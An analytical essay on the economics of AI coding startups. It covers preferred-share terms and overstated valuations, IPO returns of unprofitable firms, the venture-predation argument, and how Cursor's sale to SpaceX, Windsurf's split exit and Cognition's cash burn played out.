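A preference matters less when investors own only a small part of the company. Cognition hasn't published its terms, but suppose its December investors are entitled to get their $3 billion back. If the company sold for $39 billion, half its latest valuation, their stake would be worth $1.5 billion without the preference. Paying them the full $3 billion would cost the other owners $1.5 billion, or about 4% of the price.

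### Why headline valuations are too high

A startup's reported valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. This treats every share as equally valuable, although the newest ones often have protections that the others lack.

Suppose the startup in the example has an even chance of selling for $1 billion or $4 billion. The new investors get $1 billion either way, so $1 billion is a fair price for their shares, ignoring the time they have to wait. The reported valuation is $4 billion, but the average sale price is $2.5 billion. The founders and staff get either nothing or $3 billion, so their shares are worth $1.5 billion on average, half of what the reported valuation implies.

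In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect at 135 US unicorns. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and used a model similar to those for pricing stock options. Reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and 14 were more than twice fair value. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

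The payments company Square had one of the largest gaps. In October 2014 it sold new shares at $15.46 each. Applying that price to all 388 million shares valued the company at $6 billion. But the new shares entitled their buyers to at least $15.46 each in a sale, and at least $18.56 worth of stock each in a listing. In a working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) estimate that the company was worth $2.2 billion. Square listed a year later at $9 a share, and these buyers received extra shares to make up the shortfall from $18.56.

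Generous terms for new investors can hide a fall in a company's value. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back, which raised its reported valuation by 36%. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67% since the previous round.

Staff who accept shares or options instead of higher pay can easily overestimate their value. Some Square employees had options to buy ordinary shares at $9.11. Subtracting that from $15.46 suggests each option was worth a little over $6, but the model's estimate is $2.85.

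These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and founders may have got better terms in 2026 than in the 2010s. The protections are also worth less when a company is very likely to sell for more than its latest valuation. In the sample, the overstatement ranged from 5% to 250%. Investors competed to buy Cognition's shares three times in 2026, so the company probably didn't have to give them much protection. Its ordinary shares are still probably worth somewhat less than the $78 billion valuation implies.

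### Loss-making companies on the stock market

Stock market investors often buy shares in companies that lose money. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports that 19% of companies newly listed in the US in the 1980s had lost money over the previous year. That figure reached 78% in 1999 and 2000, and was 70% from 2011 to 2025. In 2025 it was 53%, the lowest since 2012, but about three-quarters of the technology companies listed that year were unprofitable.

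How well a company's shares perform after listing depends heavily on its revenue. Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, compares the average return on newly listed shares over the three years after their first day of trading with the return on the whole market.

| Companies listed 1980–2023 | Unprofitable when listed | Profitable when listed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30.5 points below the market | 12.7 points below |
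| Yearly sales under $100 million | 40.5 points below | 25.3 points below |
| Yearly sales over $100 million | 2.3 points below | 3.0 points below |

Among companies with more than $100 million of sales, in 2024 dollars, unprofitable ones did about as well as profitable ones. Cursor and Cognition both have sales well above that level. But when Ritter compares each company with an older one of similar size and ratio of book value to market value, the larger unprofitable companies did 5.8 points worse and the larger profitable ones 5.6 points better.

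Returns also depend on when a company lists. Outside 1999 and 2000, unprofitable technology companies with over $100 million in sales beat the market by 11 percentage points. But according to Ritter, venture-backed technology listings of all sizes from 1999 to 2024, including those at the peak of the bubble, trailed the market by almost 20.

The price of the sale or listing matters too. Venture-backed technology companies that listed in 2025 had a median value of 13.5 times their last year's sales at the end of their first day of trading, compared with 56.6 times in 1999. Cognition's December valuation of $78 billion is roughly 130 times its estimated revenue for the past twelve months. To be worth that much at the 2025 median, it would need actual yearly revenue of about $5.8 billion, almost ten times that estimate.

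Investors in 2025 distinguished between loss-making companies. The travel and expenses company Navan raised $923 million that October, and some of its backers also sold shares. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that Navan's shares then fell 35% as investors questioned its profit margin. The cloud computing company CoreWeave's losses and debt also worried investors, but its shares nearly doubled after its results beat expectations.

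The US market for new listings had recovered before SpaceX listed in June 2026. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* counts 202 listings that raised $44 billion in 2025, up from 71 that raised $7.7 billion in 2022. SpaceX listed at $135 a share, and the price passed $200 within days. *Can SpaceX Break the Post Pandemic IPO Curse* (2026), by the wealth adviser HB Wealth, predicted that 2026 would set a record for the size of listings. It warned that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were all unprofitable and expected to stay so for some time. But it also noted that index providers were willing to bend their rules to admit such large companies, which could support their share prices, since index funds must buy what the index contains.

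That description was soon out of date for two of the three companies. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and SpaceX in the third. Anthropic filed on October 26 to list on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT". It left the price range blank, and it can't sell shares until the filing takes effect.

These listings affect even coding startups that never list. A listed model maker can use its own shares to buy a startup, as SpaceX did. Private investors can also use its share price as a comparison when valuing startups, so if Anthropic's shares do poorly after it lists, investors could offer less for Cognition.

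### Selling before the losses are recovered

Critics link exits that come before profits to predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive rivals out of a market and then raising prices above the competitive level. Economists at the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s that this rarely makes sense. While prices are below cost, a company with 75% of the market and the same costs as its rivals loses three times as much as all of them combined. Rivals can also return when prices rise.

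The US Supreme Court largely accepted this view. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), it held that anyone suing over predatory pricing must prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller had a reasonable prospect, or a dangerous probability, of recovering its losses later. Lawyers call this recovery recoupment. The court reasoned that without recoupment, customers simply benefit from lower prices.

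For example, a company that loses $1 billion by charging low prices might later overcharge customers by $250 million a year. It would need four years to recover the money, or longer with interest, and new competitors would have to stay out of the market all that time. Wansley and Weinstein say the court's test is nearly impossible for a plaintiff to meet.

They argue that the test leaves out the investors, who can profit even if the company never recovers its losses. Venture funds give a startup the money to sell below cost, the startup uses it to take over a market, and the funds sell their shares to people who expect the startup to charge high prices later. Suppose early investors put $1 billion into a startup for half of its shares, and it spends it all on selling below cost. Later investors see a one-in-three chance that the startup will become a monopoly worth $15 billion, and otherwise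 expect it to be worth nothing. They value it at $5 billion, so the early investors sell their half for $2.5 billion. If the startup never becomes a monopoly, the later investors lose everything, but the early ones have still received two and a half times what they put in.

Uber is the main example in *Venture Predation*. It raised about $24 billion privately and used the money to cut fares and pay drivers more. Several taxi companies went bankrupt. Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better." Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before its 2019 listing, while telling investors that it expected an adjusted profit margin of 25% once competition eased. Benchmark, which had put $9 million into an early round, made about $5.8 billion.

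Investors in the scooter company Bird did less well. By its own figures, Bird lost $9.66 for every $10 of revenue, and it never drove out its main competitors. Its founder sold $44 million of his shares in June 2018, less than a year after the company put its first scooters on the street.

### Were the buyers misled?

One reply is that later investors can protect themselves. They know the startup is losing money and can refuse to buy if they think it will never recover the losses. If early investors expected that refusal, they would have no reason to fund below-cost prices. In the example, the buyers paid a fair price for a one-in-three chance and were unlucky.

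Wansley and Weinstein accept that buyers may be rational, since a small chance of a monopoly can be worth a lot. They think the strategy works on rational buyers too, as long as the outcome is truly uncertain. They add that private companies can hide their costs, so some buyers may mistake a subsidy for efficiency.

There is some evidence that stock market buyers pay too much. An April 2026 study by Dora Horstman, Claire Li and Wensong Zhong, which Swedroe describes in *Gaming the IPO Window*, found that private companies list almost two years sooner when similar listed companies are overvalued. Those that listed when similar companies were most overvalued then did 20% worse than expected over five years. This suggests that sellers time their listings well, but it doesn't show that they hide the losses they make by selling below cost.

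Another reply is that customers benefit, as Uber's passengers did from years of cheap rides paid for by investors. Wansley and Weinstein agree that when a company fails to dominate its market, the main effect is a transfer from investors to customers. But they argue that better competitors may have closed and that people may have made decisions based on prices that couldn't last. A driver, for example, may have bought a car because Uber's pay looked permanent. They also say that investors could have spent the money on new technology.

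Uber's later results complicate the argument. Analysts doubted that its first operating profit, reported in the second quarter of 2023, would last, but Uber went on to report operating profits of about $1.1 billion for 2023 and $2.8 billion for 2024. Its shares rose well above their listing price, so stock market investors who bought at the listing and held on were eventually in profit. The operating profits for those two years add up to less than half of what Uber lost in the three years before it listed, so they do not prove that it recouped its losses. Part of the improvement may have come from higher fares. Ride-hailing prices rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, though a shortage of drivers contributed.

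### Does the argument fit coding tools?

Cursor partly fits the description because it spent more on serving its customers than they paid, and its investors exchanged their shares for SpaceX stock before the company had recovered those losses. Courts often compare a price with the extra cost of serving more customers, which for a coding tool is mainly inference. A negative gross margin is therefore a reasonable sign that the price was below cost, as the first part of the *Brooke Group* test requires.

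The second part is much harder to meet. Cursor never controlled the market, and its share was probably falling. Developers can change tools more easily than a taxi company can win back a city. The two cases against Uber show what a plaintiff would have to prove. In one, the judge rejected a claim by the ride-hailing company Flywheel, largely because it hadn't explained why Lyft couldn't keep Uber's prices down. In the other, the judge let Sidecar's claim go ahead because network effects might have stopped Lyft from growing. Coding tools have weak network effects, and Cursor's rivals include Anthropic and OpenAI.

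Wansley and Weinstein want courts to drop the recoupment requirement. If courts keep it, they want juries to be able to infer recoupment from investors' willingness to keep funding a company at a loss. But that inference works only if investors had no other realistic way to earn a return. Cursor's investors could hope for cheaper models, more sales to large companies or a sale to a model maker, and they eventually got all three. Wansley and Weinstein also say that predatory prices are aimed at particular rivals and last for years. Cursor's worst losses came from its heaviest users, and it changed its prices to limit those losses.

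There is also little sign that Cursor's buyer, SpaceX, was misled. SpaceX had spent months training a model with Cursor before it confirmed the purchase, and it wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and Codex. The tentative agreement dated from late April, so people who bought SpaceX shares at the June listing could take it into account. SpaceX may still have paid too much, but Cursor could be useful to it without becoming a monopoly.

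The argument may fit the model makers better, since they sell heavily discounted subscriptions and supply some of the startups they compete with. The model makers might be able to charge more if independent tools closed. But the subscriptions may not lose money overall, and if Anthropic raised its prices, customers could still switch to OpenAI, Google or cheap Chinese models. A startup that sued would face the same difficulty as Flywheel.

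Low prices can still do harm that the *Brooke Group* test doesn't cover. An employer might reorganize its software teams around an agent that costs $200 a month, then find that the same work costs $2,000 once the subsidy ends. A small startup with no outside investors might close because it can't match prices subsidized by its rivals' investors. US law would give the startup little help, even if its costs were lower than those of the companies that outlasted it.

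## Three outcomes: Cursor, Windsurf and Cognition

Cursor, Windsurf and Cognition all sold coding tools that relied on other companies' models and grew with investors' money. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 with its own shares. Google hired Windsurf's leaders in July 2025, and Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf three days later. Cognition has not been sold or listed, so most of its investors' gains are unrealized.

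### Cursor's rise from $400 million to $60 billion

Investors raised their valuation of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, 150-fold in two years. The last column of the table shows the $60 billion sale price divided by each earlier valuation. These multiples don't account for dilution or later changes in SpaceX's share price.

| Date | Event | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Revenue multiple | Sale price ÷ valuation |
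|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Raised $60 million | Not published | $0.4 billion | – | 150 |
| January 2025 | Raised $105 million | About $100 million | $2.5 billion | 25 | 24 |
| June 2025 | Raised $900 million | Over $500 million | $9.9 billion | Under 20 | 6.1 |
| November 2025 | Raised $2.3 billion | Over $1 billion | $29.3 billion | 29 | 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Discussed raising $2 billion | About $2 billion | $50 billion | 25 | 1.2 |
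| June to August 2026 | Signed and completed the sale | About $2.6 billion from business customers | $60 billion | 23 | 1.0 |

As Kumaresan notes in *This AI Coding Startup Backed By Nvidia, Google*, the November valuation was nearly twelve times its early 2025 level. Run-rate revenue grew about tenfold in the same period, so most of the increase in valuation came from revenue growth.

Cursor was losing a great deal of money in November 2025, but investors who bought in that month at a $29.3 billion valuation roughly doubled their money. If that valuation included the new money, their $2.3 billion bought almost 8% of the company, a stake worth about $4.7 billion at the sale price. Their return was lower than the 3.2 times their money that investors in older companies told Gompers and colleagues they wanted, but it took only nine months.

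### A loss larger than the year's revenue

The Information reported in April 2026 that Cursor lost nearly $900 million on revenue of about $770 million in the financial year that ended that January. It spent about $2.17 for every dollar of revenue. Yet Dotan had reported in August 2025 that Cursor's monthly cash burn was in the single digits, presumably in millions of dollars, which would come to less than $120 million over a full year.

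Cursor's balance sheet helps reconcile the two reports. Cursor ended the financial year with $2.7 billion in cash, $3.1 billion in total assets and about $550 million in liabilities, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*. It had raised about $3.4 billion since its founding, so unless it had also borrowed money, it can't have used up more than about $670 million in cash. At least $200 million of the year's loss therefore hadn't used any cash by the end of January.

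Some of that was probably staff pay in shares, since Cursor's shares rose in value all year. The company also bought Graphite, a code-review startup, in December 2025, reportedly paying partly in shares. Unpaid bills may account for some of it too.

Timing could explain much of the rest. If Cursor burned less than $10 million a month until August, it must have burned most of the $670 million in the following five months, at up to $120 million a month. During those months it launched its own Composer model, bought Graphite and grew to more than 300 staff. Dotan's source may also have described an unusually good month.

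Serving customers at a loss accounted for a fairly small part of Cursor's total loss. Even if its gross margin had been minus 23% all year, as it was in the last quarter, that would account for only about $180 million. The other $700 million or so came from research, staff, marketing and similar costs. Cursor could therefore have had cheaper inference and a healthy gross margin and still made a large operating loss.

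### Why Cursor needed more than another funding round

Investors considering Cursor in early 2026 saw a company whose losses exceeded its revenue and whose main supplier, Anthropic, was overtaking it. In February, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion. That was an increase of at least $1.25 billion in about six weeks, more than Cursor's entire run-rate revenue when it announced its November funding round. The Information, in a headline, named Anthropic and computing costs as large factors behind Cursor's deal with SpaceX.

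But Cursor was about to raise $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation from Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. The article concludes that the company never needed to sell. Unless its spending had risen enormously, Cursor still had most of the $2.7 billion it held in January, which would have lasted almost two years even at $120 million a month.

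However, $2 billion would have bought little computing capacity by the standards of Cursor's rivals. Cursor said in April that a shortage of capacity had limited how far it could scale its own models, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A tenth of that capacity would cost $1.5 billion a year, almost twice Cursor's revenue in its last financial year. Renting as much as Anthropic would have used up all of Cursor's cash and the whole new round in less than four months.

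Cursor could have stayed independent, but it would still have had to buy the best models from its rivals. To stop relying on those rivals, it needed a partner with a lot of computing capacity and a reason to share it.

### The option to buy Cursor

SpaceX had the capacity because it had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. The terms of its agreement with Cursor are in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later filings. The deal went through in four steps:

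1. On April 21, SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their work together. It gave Cursor computing capacity, and the two companies began training models. Cursor contributed staff, data, prompts and code.
2. On June 15, SpaceX completed its stock market listing, which raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).
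3. On June 16, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor, paying entirely in shares.
4. On August 14, the sale took effect and Cursor became a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary.

Of the $10 billion, $1.5 billion was a penalty for ending the option agreement. The computing agreement accounted for the other $8.5 billion, which it called a "deferred services fee". SpaceX would have owed both if it had ended the option agreement, or if Cursor had ended it because of a serious breach by SpaceX. Most of the $10 billion was therefore, at least formally, payment for Cursor's work. SpaceX would have paid in cash, or in shares if the fees had come due before its listing.

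SpaceX would have owed $10 billion for walking away, so buying Cursor cost it $50 billion more than not buying it. That was also the valuation in Cursor's planned funding round. *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026), a research note from the data company PitchBook, similarly describes the price as $50 billion plus a $10 billion risk premium.

The agreement protected Cursor's owners if the company lost value. If SpaceX had walked away while Cursor was still worth $50 billion, the $10 billion fee would have raised Cursor's value to about $60 billion before tax, the same as in a sale. If Cursor had been worth only $20 billion, the fee would have raised its value to $30 billion. The fee was also about three times what investors had put into Cursor since its founding, and Cursor would not have had to issue any shares for it.

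### What Cursor's owners received

SpaceX fixed the price at $60 billion, payable in shares. The number of shares would be $60 billion divided by their average closing price over the seven trading days before completion. If the share price fell between June and August, Cursor's owners would get more shares, and SpaceX's existing shareholders would own a smaller percentage of the company.

Nordqvist reports that Cursor's shareholders received 389.3 million SpaceX shares. Staff with vested stock awards, which they had worked long enough to own, received rights to another 1.8 million before tax. SpaceX also replaced about 29.1 million unvested awards and 44.4 million options. These numbers imply that SpaceX priced its shares at roughly $129 to $143 for the deal, depending on how it counted the options. That was close to the $135 listing price and well below the June price of over $200.

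At $200 a share, SpaceX could have covered the $60 billion with 300 million shares. At the lower price, the new shares and replacement awards totaled as many as 465 million shares. *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) estimated before the listing that the purchase would dilute SpaceX's shareholders by around 3.5%. The new shares alone came to about 3% of those already outstanding, and the replacement awards could bring the total to 3.5%.

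Once the sale was complete, the formula no longer protected Cursor's owners, and their return depended partly on rockets, satellites and Musk's other plans. For example, SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), mentions that the company was evaluating a possible combination with the carmaker Tesla.

### Why SpaceX wanted it

SpaceX justified the purchase in its filing by saying that developers' prompts, corrections and design decisions could help it train its Grok models, and that Cursor could bring Grok to many more programmers. It also said coding would create steady demand for its computing capacity. The Next Web describes the purchase as an attempt to catch up, because Grok had lagged behind its rivals, especially at writing code.

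Cursor's losses were also small compared with SpaceX's existing losses. SpaceX's AI division lost $6.36 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Cursor's loss of nearly $900 million would have added about 14% to that. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the division spent $15.83 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets, almost six times the cash Cursor held in January.

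But SpaceX gives up the rent it could have charged someone else for the capacity Cursor uses. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay, that is about $38 million a month for every 10,000 GPUs. SpaceX was also renting capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude Code competes with Cursor, while it bought Cursor. Either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could later take back some of that capacity for Cursor.

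Granda called the April deal an admission that xAI was significantly behind. He argued that if xAI's models were competitive, SpaceX would not need to pay $10 billion to $60 billion for outsiders to train models on its computers. He considered 30 times run-rate revenue expensive but not irrational for Cursor. He worried most that SpaceX's AI business kept consuming money with no clear path to catching up. PitchBook valued the rest of SpaceX at about $1.5 trillion, against a rumored $2 trillion for the whole company, and Granda saw the difference as a premium for the story SpaceX was telling investors.

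Paying in shares weakens part of this criticism. If SpaceX's shares were worth only three-quarters of their market price, as PitchBook's estimate implied, then $60 billion of them was worth $45 billion. SpaceX's existing shareholders would have given up less than the headline price, and Cursor's owners would have received less. Tully also said that SpaceX was ready to use possibly overvalued shares to make large purchases. If both companies were overvalued by the same proportion, the exchange was roughly fair.

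Granda also expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if their joint training showed promise. SpaceX signed the deal eight weeks after announcing the partnership, so it had some internal results by then. The public had much less evidence. Cursor described Grok 4.6 as an early example of the joint work, but the model came out on August 12, two days before the sale closed.

### OpenAI stops supplying Cursor

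Granda also warned that SpaceX might push Cursor's customers toward Grok. He thought Cursor's best protection was that customers could use whichever model worked best. OpenAI, one of Cursor's suppliers, then reduced that choice by cutting Cursor off because of the SpaceX purchase, according to a Wired headline of September 3 listed on the job-search site Simplify. Musk helped found OpenAI, later sued it and now runs a competitor.

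According to the headline, Cursor was a $1 billion customer. If that was a yearly figure, OpenAI gave up a large account, and Cursor had been spending more than a third of its $2.7 billion run-rate revenue on OpenAI's models. Cursor's customers could no longer use one of the two leading families of coding models in Cursor. Those who preferred OpenAI's models now had a reason to use Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

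The sale gave Cursor an owner with the computing capacity to train models that could replace its suppliers', but it also led Cursor to lose a major supplier before showing that those models were good enough. A buyer that didn't compete with OpenAI might have avoided this loss, but would have been less likely to have spare computing capacity or to pay $60 billion for coding data.

### What SpaceX's results reveal about Cursor

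Gerut reports that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. Cursor can account for little of that increase. SpaceX owned it for only 48 days of the quarter, and at an annual run-rate of $2.7 billion it would have brought in about $355 million in that time. A full quarter of rent from Anthropic comes to $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue.

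Cursor's losses would be just as hard to see. If it was still losing money at the rate of its last financial year, it would have lost about $118 million in those 48 days. SpaceX's first operating profit as a listed company was $2.79 billion for the quarter, so it doesn't show whether Cursor had become profitable.

SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, so Cursor's losses could continue for years without threatening the group. Outsiders may learn more from the accounting for the purchase. Cursor's assets in January exceeded its liabilities by about $2.55 billion, or 4% of the price. SpaceX expected to record most of the price as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the fair value of what it can identify and measure. If SpaceX later writes down much of that goodwill, it will be admitting that Cursor was worth less than it paid.

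### Windsurf's four days in July 2025

Windsurf, which sold an editor much like Cursor, had a less orderly exit. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, according to press reports. In June, before any sale had gone through, Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to its Claude models, and Windsurf's customers lost a popular model. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

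The sale stalled, reportedly because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology under their partnership and sold a rival tool, Copilot. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired, and on Friday, July 11, Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Google also took a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's technology. It reportedly paid $2.4 billion in all but bought no shares.

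TechCrunch later reported that about half of that money, or $1.2 billion, went to Windsurf's investors and the other half to pay packages for the roughly 40 people Google hired. The investors had put in about $243 million, so they got back around five times their money. The packages averaged about $30 million a person, though the two founders took a large part of the total.

More than 200 other employees stayed behind in a company that had lost its leaders and its buyer. Many had expected to be paid for their shares in the OpenAI sale. Those who had joined within the past year reportedly received nothing from Google's deal, because their shares hadn't vested. Windsurf still had its product, its customers and reportedly more than $100 million in cash. It could have paid the remaining staff from this, but would then have had little left to run the business.

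Cognition approached the remaining managers that evening and signed an agreement to buy the company on Monday, July 14. It announced that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds, including the staff Google had left out on Friday. It waived the usual first-year wait for shares and immediately vested everything staff had earned up to then. But three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of these employees and offered the rest nine months' salary to leave.

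Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million for Windsurf, which had annual recurring revenue of $82 million. The price was about three times revenue, while OpenAI's offer had been almost 37 times. Much of the difference was due to the loss of the people Google had hired. Windsurf's customers were also expensive to serve. A source told TechCrunch that the company's gross margin was very negative, and that its founders had wanted to sell before competition weakened the business further.

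Google and Cognition together paid about $2.65 billion, not much less than OpenAI had offered. But in an ordinary sale, the whole price would have gone to shareholders, including staff who owned shares. Here, Google could choose whom to hire and how much to pay them, and the remaining staff depended on Cognition choosing to include them in the second deal. Windsurf shows that a large headline price guarantees nothing to people who accept shares in place of higher pay, even if investors do well.

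Anthropic had withdrawn Windsurf's direct access to Claude because OpenAI was about to buy the company. It restored access within days of Windsurf's purchase by Cognition, an independent company.

### Cognition's cash burn

Cognition was once known for spending very little. When it raised $400 million at a $10.2 billion valuation in September 2025, it announced that its total net burn since its founding had been under $20 million, an average of about $1 million a month. In August 2026, The Information reported that its cash burn was high.

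Both reports can be true. For most of the earlier period, Cognition had not yet bought Windsurf, had a small staff and sold mainly to companies. The acquisition added many employees and a product with poor margins. Cognition's revenue then grew several times over, and its inference bill probably grew with it. It also began training its own coding models. Lifetime burn includes a company's early months, when it spends little, so it is a poor guide to spending once the company is growing fast.

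Cognition's early burn figure also excludes staff pay in shares, and advance payments from customers may have reduced it. Cursor's accounts show that a company can report low burn and a large loss in the same year. Low burn may therefore be poor evidence of an efficient business, especially when the company chooses which period to report.

Cognition's independence now depends largely on the money it has raised. If it lost as much per dollar of revenue as Cursor did in its last financial year, and the whole loss was in cash, it would burn about $1.6 billion a year at its December run-rate of $1.4 billion. The $3 billion from its December round, one of the largest for a startup, would then last about 22 months, or 11 months if revenue and losses both doubled. Cognition may well be losing much less, and it probably still has money from earlier rounds.

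Cognition also depends on suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to cut it off than they had with Windsurf and Cursor, as long as it belongs to neither a model maker nor a rival of one. It can offer customers a choice of models that Cursor can no longer offer. But Cognition's Devin still competes with its suppliers' own tools.

Cognition has become harder to sell. For the December investors to make any profit, a buyer would have to pay more than $78 billion, which is 30% more than SpaceX paid for Cursor, while Cognition's run-rate is about half of Cursor's in mid-2026. Few companies could afford that. Several of those that could are model makers, and Cognition might lose its other suppliers if one of them bought it. Its latest investors therefore depend more on a public listing as its valuation rises.

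### Why these cases are not typical

Model makers shaped all three companies' choices. Windsurf and Cursor each lost a model supplier because of who was buying them, and Cognition has to keep buying models from its competitors. None of the three has shown that its customers pay enough to cover all its costs. Early investors in Cursor and Windsurf still made money, because larger companies wanted the startups' data, engineers or place in developers' work.

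The buyers were also unusual. SpaceX had a struggling AI business, spare computing capacity and newly listed shares that investors valued at around $2 trillion. Google could spend $2.4 billion on a license and about 40 people. The purchases took place within 13 months of each other, during a boom when investors and technology companies competed for the same few coding startups. A startup looking for a buyer after the boom may find none of these conditions.

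Survivorship bias is a problem here too, since most startups never attract a multibillion-dollar offer. Even a popular coding tool can fail. Kite, an early AI coding assistant, had about 500,000 monthly users when its founder announced in 2022 that it had closed. He said that individual developers would not pay for it and that the technology had not been good enough. Its successors still face the problem of turning popularity among developers into revenue.

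Losses on failed startups can outweigh the gain from one success. Suppose an investor had put equal amounts into thirty coding startups in early 2025, including Cursor at its $2.5 billion valuation. Cursor would have returned 24 times the amount invested in it. If the other twenty-nine had failed and returned nothing, the investor would still have lost a fifth of the total.
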